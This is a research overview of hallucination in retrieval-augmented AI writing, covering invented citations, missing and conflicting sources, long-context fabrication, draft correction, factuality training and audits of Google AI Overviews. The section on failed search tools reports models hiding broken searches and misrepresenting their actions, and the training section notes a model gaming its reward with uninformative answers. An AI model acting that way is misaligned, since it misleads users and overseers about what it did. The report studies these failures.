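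*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o without search invented 78–90% of its citations when it answered questions about scientific literature. The paper's own system, which searches 45 million papers, cited sources about as accurately as human experts. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Opus 4.5 seem to invent far fewer references than GPT-4o even without search, though the tests differ. Search is still a more reliable way to prevent invented references than using a newer model, because a model can copy the title and web address from a page it has just retrieved.

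In long conversations outside programming, hallucination rates rose in later turns because the model's input included its own earlier answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones. The same could happen when a teacher asks for several revisions of a lesson in one chat, so it may be safer to correct the draft and paste it into a new chat.

The HalluHard judge is also imperfect. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched human verdicts 87.9% of the time, more often than those of the other automatic judges. The true hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 with search could therefore be several points above or below 30%, but an error of that size could hardly explain the drop from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions.

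### Why the two tests give such different results

OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking without search, as did Fan and colleagues. OpenAI found an error rate of 1.1–3.7%, while Fan and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 64.8% on average and 83.8% on medical guidelines. Differences between the tests must explain most of this gap.

The definition of an error probably matters most. OpenAI's grader accepts a true claim if any web page confirms it, while the HalluHard judge also counts true claims with bad citations as hallucinations. It seems unlikely that 83.8% of what GPT-5-thinking wrote about medical guidelines was false.

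HalluHard's questions are also harder, since half of those about research concern papers with few citations. On SimpleQA, however, search removed nearly all of gpt-5-thinking's errors, even though the model often got the questions wrong from memory. OpenAI found that it answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly without web access. With search, it answered 95.1% correctly, according to Fan and colleagues. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong.

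The SimpleQA result suggests that obscurity isn't the main reason models with search still do badly on HalluHard. Each SimpleQA question has one short answer, and finding a web page that states it is usually enough. A HalluHard answer has to describe what long documents contain, often in several sentences, and attach the right source to each claim. Looking up a date or a name for a lesson is like answering a SimpleQA question, but summarising a long page about how fossils form is more like HalluHard.

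If museums and encyclopedias cover the subject of the fossil lesson well, OpenAI's results suggest that only a small share of the lesson's claims would be false. HalluHard suggests that a much larger share of the lesson's citations might not support the text. A poor citation would rarely mislead a child reading the passage, but a teacher who relies on the citations would find the passage harder to check.

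Neither test covers facts that appear only on one or two little-known web pages. The people in OpenAI's biography test have Wikipedia pages, and the facts in HalluHard come largely from published papers, guidelines and court cases. The closest evidence is from Zhao and colleagues, who found that models from 2024 were less accurate on subjects without a Wikipedia page, even when the models could search.

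A model may also fail to identify when a question about an obscure subject requires a search. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about little-known artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items, and often guessed about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains enough about the real items for a model to attempt an answer, but not enough for it to answer correctly. A village with a few mentions in the training data could cause the same problem. Software for local lessons should therefore always search for such details instead of letting the model decide whether to search.

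## Experiments on missing, conflicting and excessive sources

A system that always searches for local details may still not find them. The pages may omit the fact, state it incorrectly, or contain so much text that the model overlooks the right sentence. Researchers have studied these failures by controlling what text a model receives and counting its errors.

### Where errors enter the pipeline

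In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) traced wrong answers to the first stage that failed. Their system has four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking with a second model, and writing the answer. It gave 832 wrong answers to 3,108 questions about company, court and medical documents.

They describe 16 types of error across the four stages. In one chunking error, a passage explaining why the Philippines has so many typhoons called it only "the country", so the search missed the passage. In a retrieval error, the question was which year a company's governance report covered. The search found parts of the report but not the year, and the model offered 2018 and 2021, which the text happened to mention. In a writing error, the model judged December 2021 to be earlier than October 2021.

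The table shows how software assigned the 832 errors to stages and how people assigned a sample of 377. The last column gives the software's count after Leung and colleagues improved the system.

| First stage to fail | Errors, by software | Share, by software | Share, by people | Errors after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 29% | 20% | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 31% | 43% | 130 |
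| Reranking | 59 | 7% | 12% | 28 |
| Writing | 272 | 33% | 25% | 288 |

The software and the people chose the same stage for only 58% of the sample, so the figures in individual rows are rough, but both traced at least two-thirds of the errors to stages before writing. Leung and colleagues made two simple changes, splitting documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length and passing more chunks to the writing model. Total errors fell by 36%, to 534. Writing errors rose slightly, perhaps because the model misread the good evidence it now received for some questions that had previously failed for lack of evidence.

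The share of errors from each stage depends on the system. When Zhao and colleagues examined commercial models with web search in 2024, most errors arose in the writing stage. Leung and colleagues also exclude faults in the documents themselves, so their scheme does not cover errors such as a misprinted date on a web page.

### Passages that do not contain the answer

If the retrieved pages lack a fact, the model should leave it out or say that it can't find it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often models do this. It defines a context as sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

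A source can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. For example, a page that misprints the date of Mary Anning's plesiosaur is sufficient for a question about that date. Two pages that contradict each other are insufficient unless something in the text resolves the contradiction.

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer each of 115 difficult questions. It was sufficient for 63 and insufficient for 52. The table shows how often five models from 2024 answered wrongly or abstained. The remaining answers were correct.

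| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All five models abstained at least half the time when the context was insufficient. When they did answer, four of them were wrong 71–81% of the time, and GPT-4o was wrong 40% of the time. With sufficient context, 4–26% of their answers were wrong. The samples are too small to rank the models, but the gap between the two conditions is large.

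Some of the answers marked wrong despite sufficient context may not be model errors. In their larger tests, Joren and colleagues found cases where the source's answer differed from the benchmark's answer key, so a model that copied the source was marked wrong.

Adding documents also makes models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question in one set without retrieved text, but only 18.6% with it. Some of that drop is desirable, because the answers in that set change over time and a model without search is right to decline. The problem is clearer in results for Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 500 multi-step questions. Retrieval raised the share of correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8% and reduced abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, but wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%.

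Joren and colleagues tried to fix this by training Mistral on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. On the same questions, the retrained model abstained only 1–2% of the time and gave wrong answers about 75% of the time, which was worse than before.

A separate check worked better. A second model judges whether the retrieved text is sufficient, and a simple formula combines that judgement with the first model's confidence to decide whether to show the answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those shown by 2–10%. Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because on the larger sets of questions the strongest models still answered 35–62% correctly in such cases, often from parametric knowledge. Refusing may still be better for a child's lesson, which can leave out a missing fact.

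Newer models are slightly better at abstaining, based on evidence from 2025. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with missing details or no possible answer. The model declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. These questions didn't come with retrieved pages, so the rates for RAG could differ.

### When the search tool fails

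Sometimes a model gets no pages because the search service is down or blocks the request. This is easy to miss in a lesson, since a passage written from memory can read exactly like one written from sources. OpenAI simulated the problem in its tests for GPT-5 by disabling the browsing tool or making it return error codes. It counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, which happened 61% of the time with o3 and 11% with gpt-5-thinking.

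OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation by giving it tasks with broken tools and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The test therefore shows that the training worked on the kind of failure it covered. It is weaker evidence about other failures, such as a search that runs normally but returns an outdated copy of a page.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a further improvement on a similar test. The model gets a task that normally requires search, but search is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra in the new family. The improvement was smaller for the smallest model, GPT-6 Luna, which failed about a third as often as its predecessor.

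OpenAI's text gives only these ratios, but they set an upper limit on the failure rates. GPT-5.6 Sol can't have failed more than 100% of the time, so Astra failed at most 10% of the time and GPT-6 Sol at most about 6%. The true rates are probably much lower. They aren't directly comparable with the 11% for gpt-5-thinking, because the tests define failure differently. Still, stronger models have improved most clearly at not hiding failed searches.

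Even when a model reports that a search failed, the teacher using the lesson software may not see the warning. For example, the model may write "I couldn't search the web" above the passage, but the program may save only the passage. Ordinary code can record whether each search succeeded, which is safer than relying on the model to report it.

### When a page contradicts what the model knows

A model may also receive a page that disagrees with its parametric knowledge, and must then choose between them. *ClashEval* (2024) gives results for questions on which either the model's own answer or the document's answer was right, but not both. The first column of figures shows how often each model replaced its own correct answer with the document's wrong one. The second shows how often it kept its own wrong answer when the document was right.

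| Model | Followed a wrong document | Ignored a right document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All five models were far more likely to trust a wrong document than to ignore a right one. Claude Opus trusted wrong documents much less often than GPT-4o did, but ignored right ones about as rarely. A model can therefore resist errors without distrusting sources in general, and Opus could evidently tell some bad information from good.

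We can use these measured rates to estimate when search helps, in place of the invented figures in the earlier break-even model. Suppose each fact comes with one page, and the model's errors are independent of the page's errors. The answer is right if the model and the page are both right, and wrong if both are wrong. When they conflict, we use the rates from *ClashEval*. The accuracy figures for the model and the pages in this table are still invented.

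| Facts and pages | Model right without search | Page right | Error without search | Error with search, GPT-4o | Error with search, Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous facts, careful pages | 98% | 99% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Famous facts, average pages | 98% | 95% | 2% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Obscure facts, average pages | 50% | 95% | 50% | 8.8% | 8.2% |

Average pages help with obscure facts, as in the earlier model, but here they add errors about famous ones. A program looking up a famous fact, such as the year of Anning's plesiosaur, should therefore use a museum or an encyclopedia, or not search at all.

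Real searches usually return several pages, and a correct page may outweigh a wrong one. But if all the pages copied the same misprint, the extra pages would make the error look better supported.

*ClashEval* tested models from 2024, and how the rates have changed since is hard to guess. Newer models know more, so a wrong page has more correct knowledge to displace. They may also be better at recognising an implausible claim. But developers often want models to follow the supplied documents closely, and groundedness tests reward that. A teacher who supplies the class textbook would probably want the same, even where the model's training suggests a different answer. A good lesson writer would need to trust the textbook more than a tourist guide, and a single rate of "following the document" doesn't measure that.

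### When there is too much text

Models can accept very long inputs but don't use all of the text equally well, so adding more pages may not make up for missing evidence. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on collections of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The shortest is roughly 24,000 English words. A STORM run with 405 search results would reach the longest if the software put every result, at about 500 tokens each, into one prompt.

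The study processed 172 billion tokens. Roig's software created a database of invented facts, then used templates to generate documents and questions from it. Because the correct answers were known in advance, ordinary code could score the responses without an LLM judge. Some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. Roig counts any specific answer to these as a fabrication.

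With 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.2% of such questions, and the median model to about 25%. With 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.5's rate rose to 3.2%. With 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. However, only 11 of the 35 models could take inputs that long, and GLM 4.5 could not, so comparing the best result at each length mixes the effect of length with a change of models. The table shows results for five models that Roig tested at all three lengths.

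| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

All 11 models fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, but the increase ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 62. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of 26 models and fell for the other seven. Each figure is the model's lowest rate across four randomness settings, so a school using the default setting would probably see somewhat more fabrication.

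A model that was good at finding facts could still fabricate answers when the facts were missing. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of simple questions correctly when a document contained the answer. When no document did, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated an answer 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5%. A developer who tests a lesson-writing system only on topics that its library covers would miss this difference.

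Newer versions weren't always better either. At 32,000 tokens, the rate fell from 26.5% for DeepSeek V3 to 6.4% for V3.1, but it rose from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 7.0% for GLM 4.6 and 16.3% for GLM 4.7. Roig didn't test closed models such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the study doesn't show how much long inputs raise the rate for the strongest current models. It also used questions with short answers, so the rates for lessons could differ.

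The simplest remedy is to send fewer passages. In *Micro-Macro Retrieval*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passages per search on one set of questions. Their system answered 38.3% correctly with three passages, 40.1% with five and 39.4% with eight. The differences are slight but suggest that extra passages soon stop helping.

Their main idea is to keep the important facts close to the words the model is writing. Earlier tests had found that GPT-3.5 often missed an answer in the middle of a long input. In the new system, the model works in two phases:

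- While reasoning, it searches Wikipedia and saves each useful fact as a short labelled note.
- While answering, it fetches the relevant note just before it writes the words that depend on it.

Feng and colleagues trained small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to save notes while searching and reasoning. They rewarded correct final answers, correct notes, and answers that matched the notes. The main comparison was with ReSearch, which also learns to search while reasoning but doesn't save notes. On four sets of multi-step questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o mini, was 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points higher than ReSearch's. The smaller model scored up to 1.4 points higher on three sets and 0.9 points lower on the fourth.

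Fetching each note at the right moment accounts for only part of this gain. On the hardest set, ReSearch scored 33.4%, the new system scored 34.7% when it received all its notes at once, and the full system scored 35.4%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from picking out the important facts. The advantage was sometimes larger when a prompt combined several questions. With three questions per prompt, the full system beat ReSearch by 1.8 to 3.7 points.

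These tests score short answers and don't count false claims in paragraphs, although the paper presents the method as a way to reduce hallucination in long text. The method is still easy to adapt for lessons. A lesson program could save a note such as "plesiosaur, 1823, museum page" and supply it when the model reaches the sentence that needs it. The note would also show the teacher where the year came from, though the year could still be wrong.

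### One wrong date, from search result to lesson

Suppose a search for Mary Anning's plesiosaur returns two pages. A tourist guide misprints the year as 1832, and a museum page gives the correct year, 1823. As in the earlier chunking example, the software splits the museum page, leaving the year in a chunk that names neither Anning nor the plesiosaur. In the scheme Leung and colleagues use, this is a context mismatch at the chunking stage. The chunk with the correct year matches the query poorly and never reaches the prompt. The passage from the guide names both Anning and the plesiosaur, so it ranks near the top.

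The prompt now contains only one year, and it is wrong. The passage still passes a check for sufficient context because it answers the question. The writing model may have learned the correct year in training, but the models in the *ClashEval* table replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 31–63% of such conflicts. If the model takes notes, it saves 1832 and retrieves it just before writing the sentence, which makes the misprint even more likely to appear in the final text.

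The draft cites the guide, so it passes tests of groundedness and citation support. Editing for reading level shortens the sentence but keeps the year. Unless a later check finds another source, the teacher receives a clear sentence with a working link to a page that gives the same year.

Better chunking could change the outcome. If the software kept Anning's name in the same chunk as the correct year, both dates would probably reach the prompt. The context would then be contradictory, and so no longer sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. The program could leave out the year or show the teacher both passages. In Leung and colleagues' experiment, splitting at sentence boundaries and passing on more chunks reduced context mismatches from 207 to 78.

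This works only because a second page has the right year. If the parish website misprints the year the village quarry opened and no other page gives the year, the program has no conflict to detect. The model is unlikely to supply the correct year either, so the mistake would pass through every stage. Only someone with local knowledge or access to the parish records could catch it.

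## Experiments on checking and correcting the draft

Retrieval can also happen after the draft is written. The software searches for evidence on each claim in the draft, then keeps, rewrites or deletes the claim. A search about one claim can find a page that a search about the whole topic missed. But a faulty check can turn a true sentence into a false one.

### The algorithm and its origins

A typical program works in five steps:

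1. It splits the draft into atomic claims.
2. It writes a question about each claim and searches for the answer.
3. A model decides whether the best passages support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it.
4. Depending on the verdict, the program keeps, rewrites or deletes the claim.
5. It puts the text back together and may check it again.

Most of this procedure comes from *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022). Their system used the language model PaLM to write questions about a passage and ran a Google search for each one. PaLM then checked whether the passage and the best search extract gave the same answer, and edited the passage if they didn't. The system rejected any edit that changed more than 50 characters or half of the text.

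Searching with a question works better than searching with the claim itself. One passage stated that California produces the most peaches, and searching for that sentence found an article making the same claim. Searching for the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. This revealed the disagreement but not which article was right.

In passages that answered factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the passages kept their original intent. An older editing system reached 48.3% but kept the intent of only 16%, often because it cut a passage down to one sentence. Some of RARR's edits added errors. In one passage, it changed the network that aired the series *In the Heat of the Night* from NBC, which was correct, to MeTV. Its search had found a page about watching the series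 on MeTV, which showed repeats years later.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) found in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* that checking a draft with separate questions can help even without a search. In their method, a model writes a draft, lists questions that would test it, answers them from what it learned in training and revises the draft. The best versions leave the draft out of the prompt when the model answers, because otherwise the model tends to repeat the draft's mistakes.

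On biographies, the method raised the FActScore of Llama 65B from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Judging by these averages, supported claims fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that their system beat Perplexity, which scored 61.6% with search. But they used the automatic judge that had scored Perplexity ten points too low in the original FActScore study, so the judge's error may explain the lead. Even with this judge, Perplexity scored higher on very rare facts.

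### Correcting drafts written with and without search

RARR is slow because it runs a search for every question. Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*, describe a faster method, retrieval-augmented correction. It searches once, using the original request, and uses the same pages for every claim. If the model had those pages when it wrote the draft, the program corrects only the claims that the pages contradict and keeps those they don't mention. If the model drafted from memory, the program sends every claim for correction without first judging it, since many more are likely to be wrong. On biographies, RAC took 3.9 times as long as simply writing with search, while RARR took 70 times as long.

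Li and Flanigan report improvements of up to 30% and say the method works with or without retrieval during drafting. In their FActScore results for biographies, nearly all of the benefit comes when the model drafts without retrieval.

| Model | From memory | From memory, then RAC | With search | With search, then RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 92.9% |
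| Llama 2 7B | 48.7% | 79.8% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 80.0% | 90.3% | 91.2% |

The gains of about 30 points all came from small models writing from memory. When the models drafted with search, correction added at most 1.3 points. For every model except GPT-4o, searching before drafting worked better than correcting afterwards. On 100 LongFact requests, RAC raised GPT-4o's score from 71.9% to 73.6% without search and from 82.9% to 83.0% with it, both well within the margin of error. Some gains with search were much larger on TruthfulQA, another set of questions, but those scores come from comparing an answer's wording with lists of correct and incorrect answers, not from counting false claims.

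One would expect only a small gain when the check uses the same pages as the draft, since it can't catch errors copied from them. Correction can also make a draft worse. When Li and Flanigan applied RARR to the biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written with search, the score fell from 93.4% to 85.5%.

### Deleting or rewriting

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways to repair an unsupported claim: deleting it, replacing it with text from the source, or having a model rewrite it. The experiment used 916 answers that a detector had flagged, from a collection in which people had marked the unsupported passages. A second model estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and the program repaired claims that scored below 50%. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the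 program could delete the claim instead.

Three language models then judged whether each answer contained anything unsupported. The last three columns show how many percentage points the share of faulty answers fell by.

| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 72% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
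| Rewrite | 79% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, so deletion probably leaves fewer unsupported claims than rewriting. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Gemma failed 99% of the answers before any repair, including 98% of those that people had marked as clean, so it couldn't register much improvement. Qwen recorded the largest improvement, but the same Qwen model had chosen which claims to repair, so it may have missed the same errors both times.

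Each judge also gave one verdict per answer, so an answer that went from four unsupported claims to one still counted as faulty. Rewriting may therefore have removed many more errors than these figures indicate, or fewer if the judges were wrong. The 28.4-point figure does not measure the share of errors that rewriting fixes.

The measure also favours deletion, since an empty answer contains nothing unsupported. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also reporting whether the supported content of the original answer was kept. In one example from Mulakkayala and colleagues, a claim included a woman's possible prison sentence, which was in the source, and her arrest date, which was not. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the prison sentence.

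However, keeping more text doesn't always preserve its meaning. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual. The program replaced this with the source's statement that "the menu is too scattered and overwhelming". The source fully supported the new sentence, but it was about the menu instead of the ambiance, and the study still counted it as retained content. In a lesson, the same kind of repair could replace a sentence about Anning's discovery with one about the museum's opening hours.

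*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) explores another option, making uncertain claims vaguer. If a lesson gives an exact opening year for the village quarry but the program can't confirm it, "in the nineteenth century" may be safe. The sentence is still useful to a child, provided the vaguer claim is true.

### When the checker is wrong

The repairs depend on the model that decides which claims are faulty. Mulakkayala and colleagues found that their program edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer that it edited. Some of those edits may have removed errors the annotators missed, but many probably removed sound claims.

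A more recent audit, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), used stronger models. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each claim against passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that the passages contradicted. Three runs of each of four search settings produced 1,920 final answers.

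The researchers examined all 606 claims that the first check had flagged, and a doctor confirmed the real errors. Only 284 of the claims, or 47%, were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the rest followed a different source or a different version of the guidelines.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the program cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold, leaving real errors in 1.7% of final answers. But that count covers only claims the checker still flagged at the end. The doctor's review of 100 claims the checker had accepted suggests that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. If so, the first check caught only 284 of about 736 errors, or 39%. The true share caught could be anywhere from 23% to 75%, but the reduction in hallucinated content is probably much smaller than tenfold.

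Correction introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in final answers. Often, the checker had flagged a correct claim and GPT-5.4 then rewrote it into an error. This is a strong argument for deleting flagged claims rather than rewriting them when the checker is unreliable, because a false alarm then removes a true sentence from the lesson without putting a false one in its place.

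Repeating the check catches more errors. A single run found 36–41% of the 59 distinct errors known from the audit, and three runs together found 71–80%. Each run cost less than two cents per answer, so repeating the check is cheap, but repeated runs also produce more false alarms.

### A budget for one lesson

If a lesson makes 60 claims and an average of 4% are false, it has 2.4 false claims and 57.6 true ones. Checking each claim with one question takes 60 searches, and reading five pages for each, as RARR does, means reading 300 pages. RAC needs one search, or none if the model already used search to write the draft.

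The table compares two checkers, and in each case the program deletes every claim the checker flags. The strict checker catches 86% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 27% of the others, the rates Mulakkayala and colleagues measured against human labels. The cautious checker catches about 39% and wrongly flags about 2%, rates estimated from the cardiology audit. The last row assumes that errors are independent.

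| | No check | Strict checker | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| False claims left | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Correct claims removed | 0 | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| Claims left in the lesson | 60 | 42 | 58 |
| Lessons free of error | 9% | 71% | 23% |

The strict checker leaves most lessons free of errors but removes more than a quarter of the correct claims. A program could instead use it to choose about 18 claims for the teacher to review. Neither set of rates comes from school lessons, and the strict checker's rates measure groundedness, not factuality. The strict checker would probably raise false alarms more often for local history, which few pages cover.

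### Training a model to agree with sources

Developers can also use retrieved pages to train the model, so that it makes fewer errors in the first draft. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each request and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward gives an answer 1 point if a second model finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. Training maximises

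average reward − β × drift from the original model

where β sets how strongly training discourages change.

A reward based on the share of correct claims is easier to exploit than a binary reward. An answer with ten claims, one of them false, scores 90%. Adding ten trivial true statements raises the score to 95% without fixing the error, while the binary reward stays at 0. The table compares the two kinds of reward on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

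| Measure | Before training | Share-based reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long texts | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Quality of open-ended answers (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced errors more and did little damage to general skills. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the lost detail was mostly false. On short questions, the model also learned to abstain, though this meant withholding a few answers it would have got right. When Chen and colleagues set β too low, the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative answers.

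The method is less promising for facts with little web coverage, such as details about a village quarry, because an invented detail earns full reward if no retrieved page contradicts it. Chen and colleagues also dropped training requests for which they found fewer than three pages. The trained model writes from memory, so the experiment doesn't show how much this training would help a model that also searches.

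In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write from retrieved pages. Their software extracts key facts from the pages and merges them into a checklist. The model's reward is the share of the checklist that its answer covers, reduced if the answer is too long.

Compared with ordinary prompting with retrieved pages, the training raised the share of expected facts included in LongFact answers from 49.6% to 72.8%. On a second benchmark, the hallucination rate fell from 37.0% to 20.9%. Training on example answers had already reduced it to 22.6%, so the new reward mainly improved coverage. Without the length penalty, answers grew longer and the share of expected facts on LongFact fell to 56.2%.

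Wang and colleagues tested only question answering, which leaves the effect on other skills unknown. They acknowledge that the reward ignores style, coherence and readability. A model that learned to fit as many facts as possible into a passage could easily write something too dense for a nine-year-old, so a version for lessons would also need to reward the right reading level.

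## Audits of AI search products in use

A teacher who wants a lesson drafted from the web will usually use a finished product, such as ChatGPT or Google's search page. Outsiders can't see how such a product ranks pages or what its prompt contains, so auditors send it questions and check the answers. Most test it only with search on, so their results show how much error remains but not how much search removed. If 9% of a product's answers are wrong, the same model might have got 5% or 50% wrong without search.

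### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the short written answers, with links to sources, that Google places above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the overviews' factual claims. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

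| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11% of claims counted as unsupported. For example, one overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For most of the unsupported claims, the overviews cited pages that didn't contain the claim, although NPR describes these claims as lacking citations.

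The 11% counts claims that the cited pages didn't support, including some that were true. For example, some overviews gave a correct temperature from Google's weather data, but the cited forecast had changed by the time the researchers saved it. Their software also couldn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. But only 20 of those verdicts were on claims that the model had marked as clearly stated, too few to show how often it marks a claim that way wrongly.

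About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims. If each overview contained 13 claims, roughly the average, and the unsupported ones were scattered at random, only 22% would have none. Unsupported claims therefore seem to cluster in certain overviews, although differences in the overviews' length probably explain part of the gap.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, also tested whether the answers in Google's AI Overviews were right. It ran the test for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which search helped GPT-5 so much. The share of correct answers rose from 85% in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, to 91% in early 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3 (Chandler, 2026, *Google AI Overviews*).

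The news site The Decoder reports that the linked sources did not support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. These figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and supported by their sources fell from about 54% to about 40%.

Oumi found that a third of all claims were unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. The rate is probably higher mainly because Oumi compared the claims only with the short extracts that Google's links highlight, so supporting text elsewhere on the page didn't count. Oumi also used its own model to assess support and checked only a small sample of the results by hand. Its figure may still be a fair guide to how often teachers would find a claim unsupported if they read only the highlighted text.

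### Chatbots and recent news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a 2026 audit, includes a test without search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions between 9 and 22 February. The questions came from same-day BBC News articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In the test without search, accuracy was 51–61%, compared with 89–97% when search was available.

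News is close to the best case for search, because the models can't have learned about the events in training. The multiple-choice format also helped the models. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

Suzgun and colleagues then classified the 1,497 errors that the chatbots made with search on. The search found nothing adequate in 39% of cases, and in 33% it found a page on the right topic with different details. The chatbots misread the right page in only 3% of cases. Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that most errors arose in the writing, but their models wrote whole paragraphs, which gives more opportunities for mistakes than choosing one of five options.

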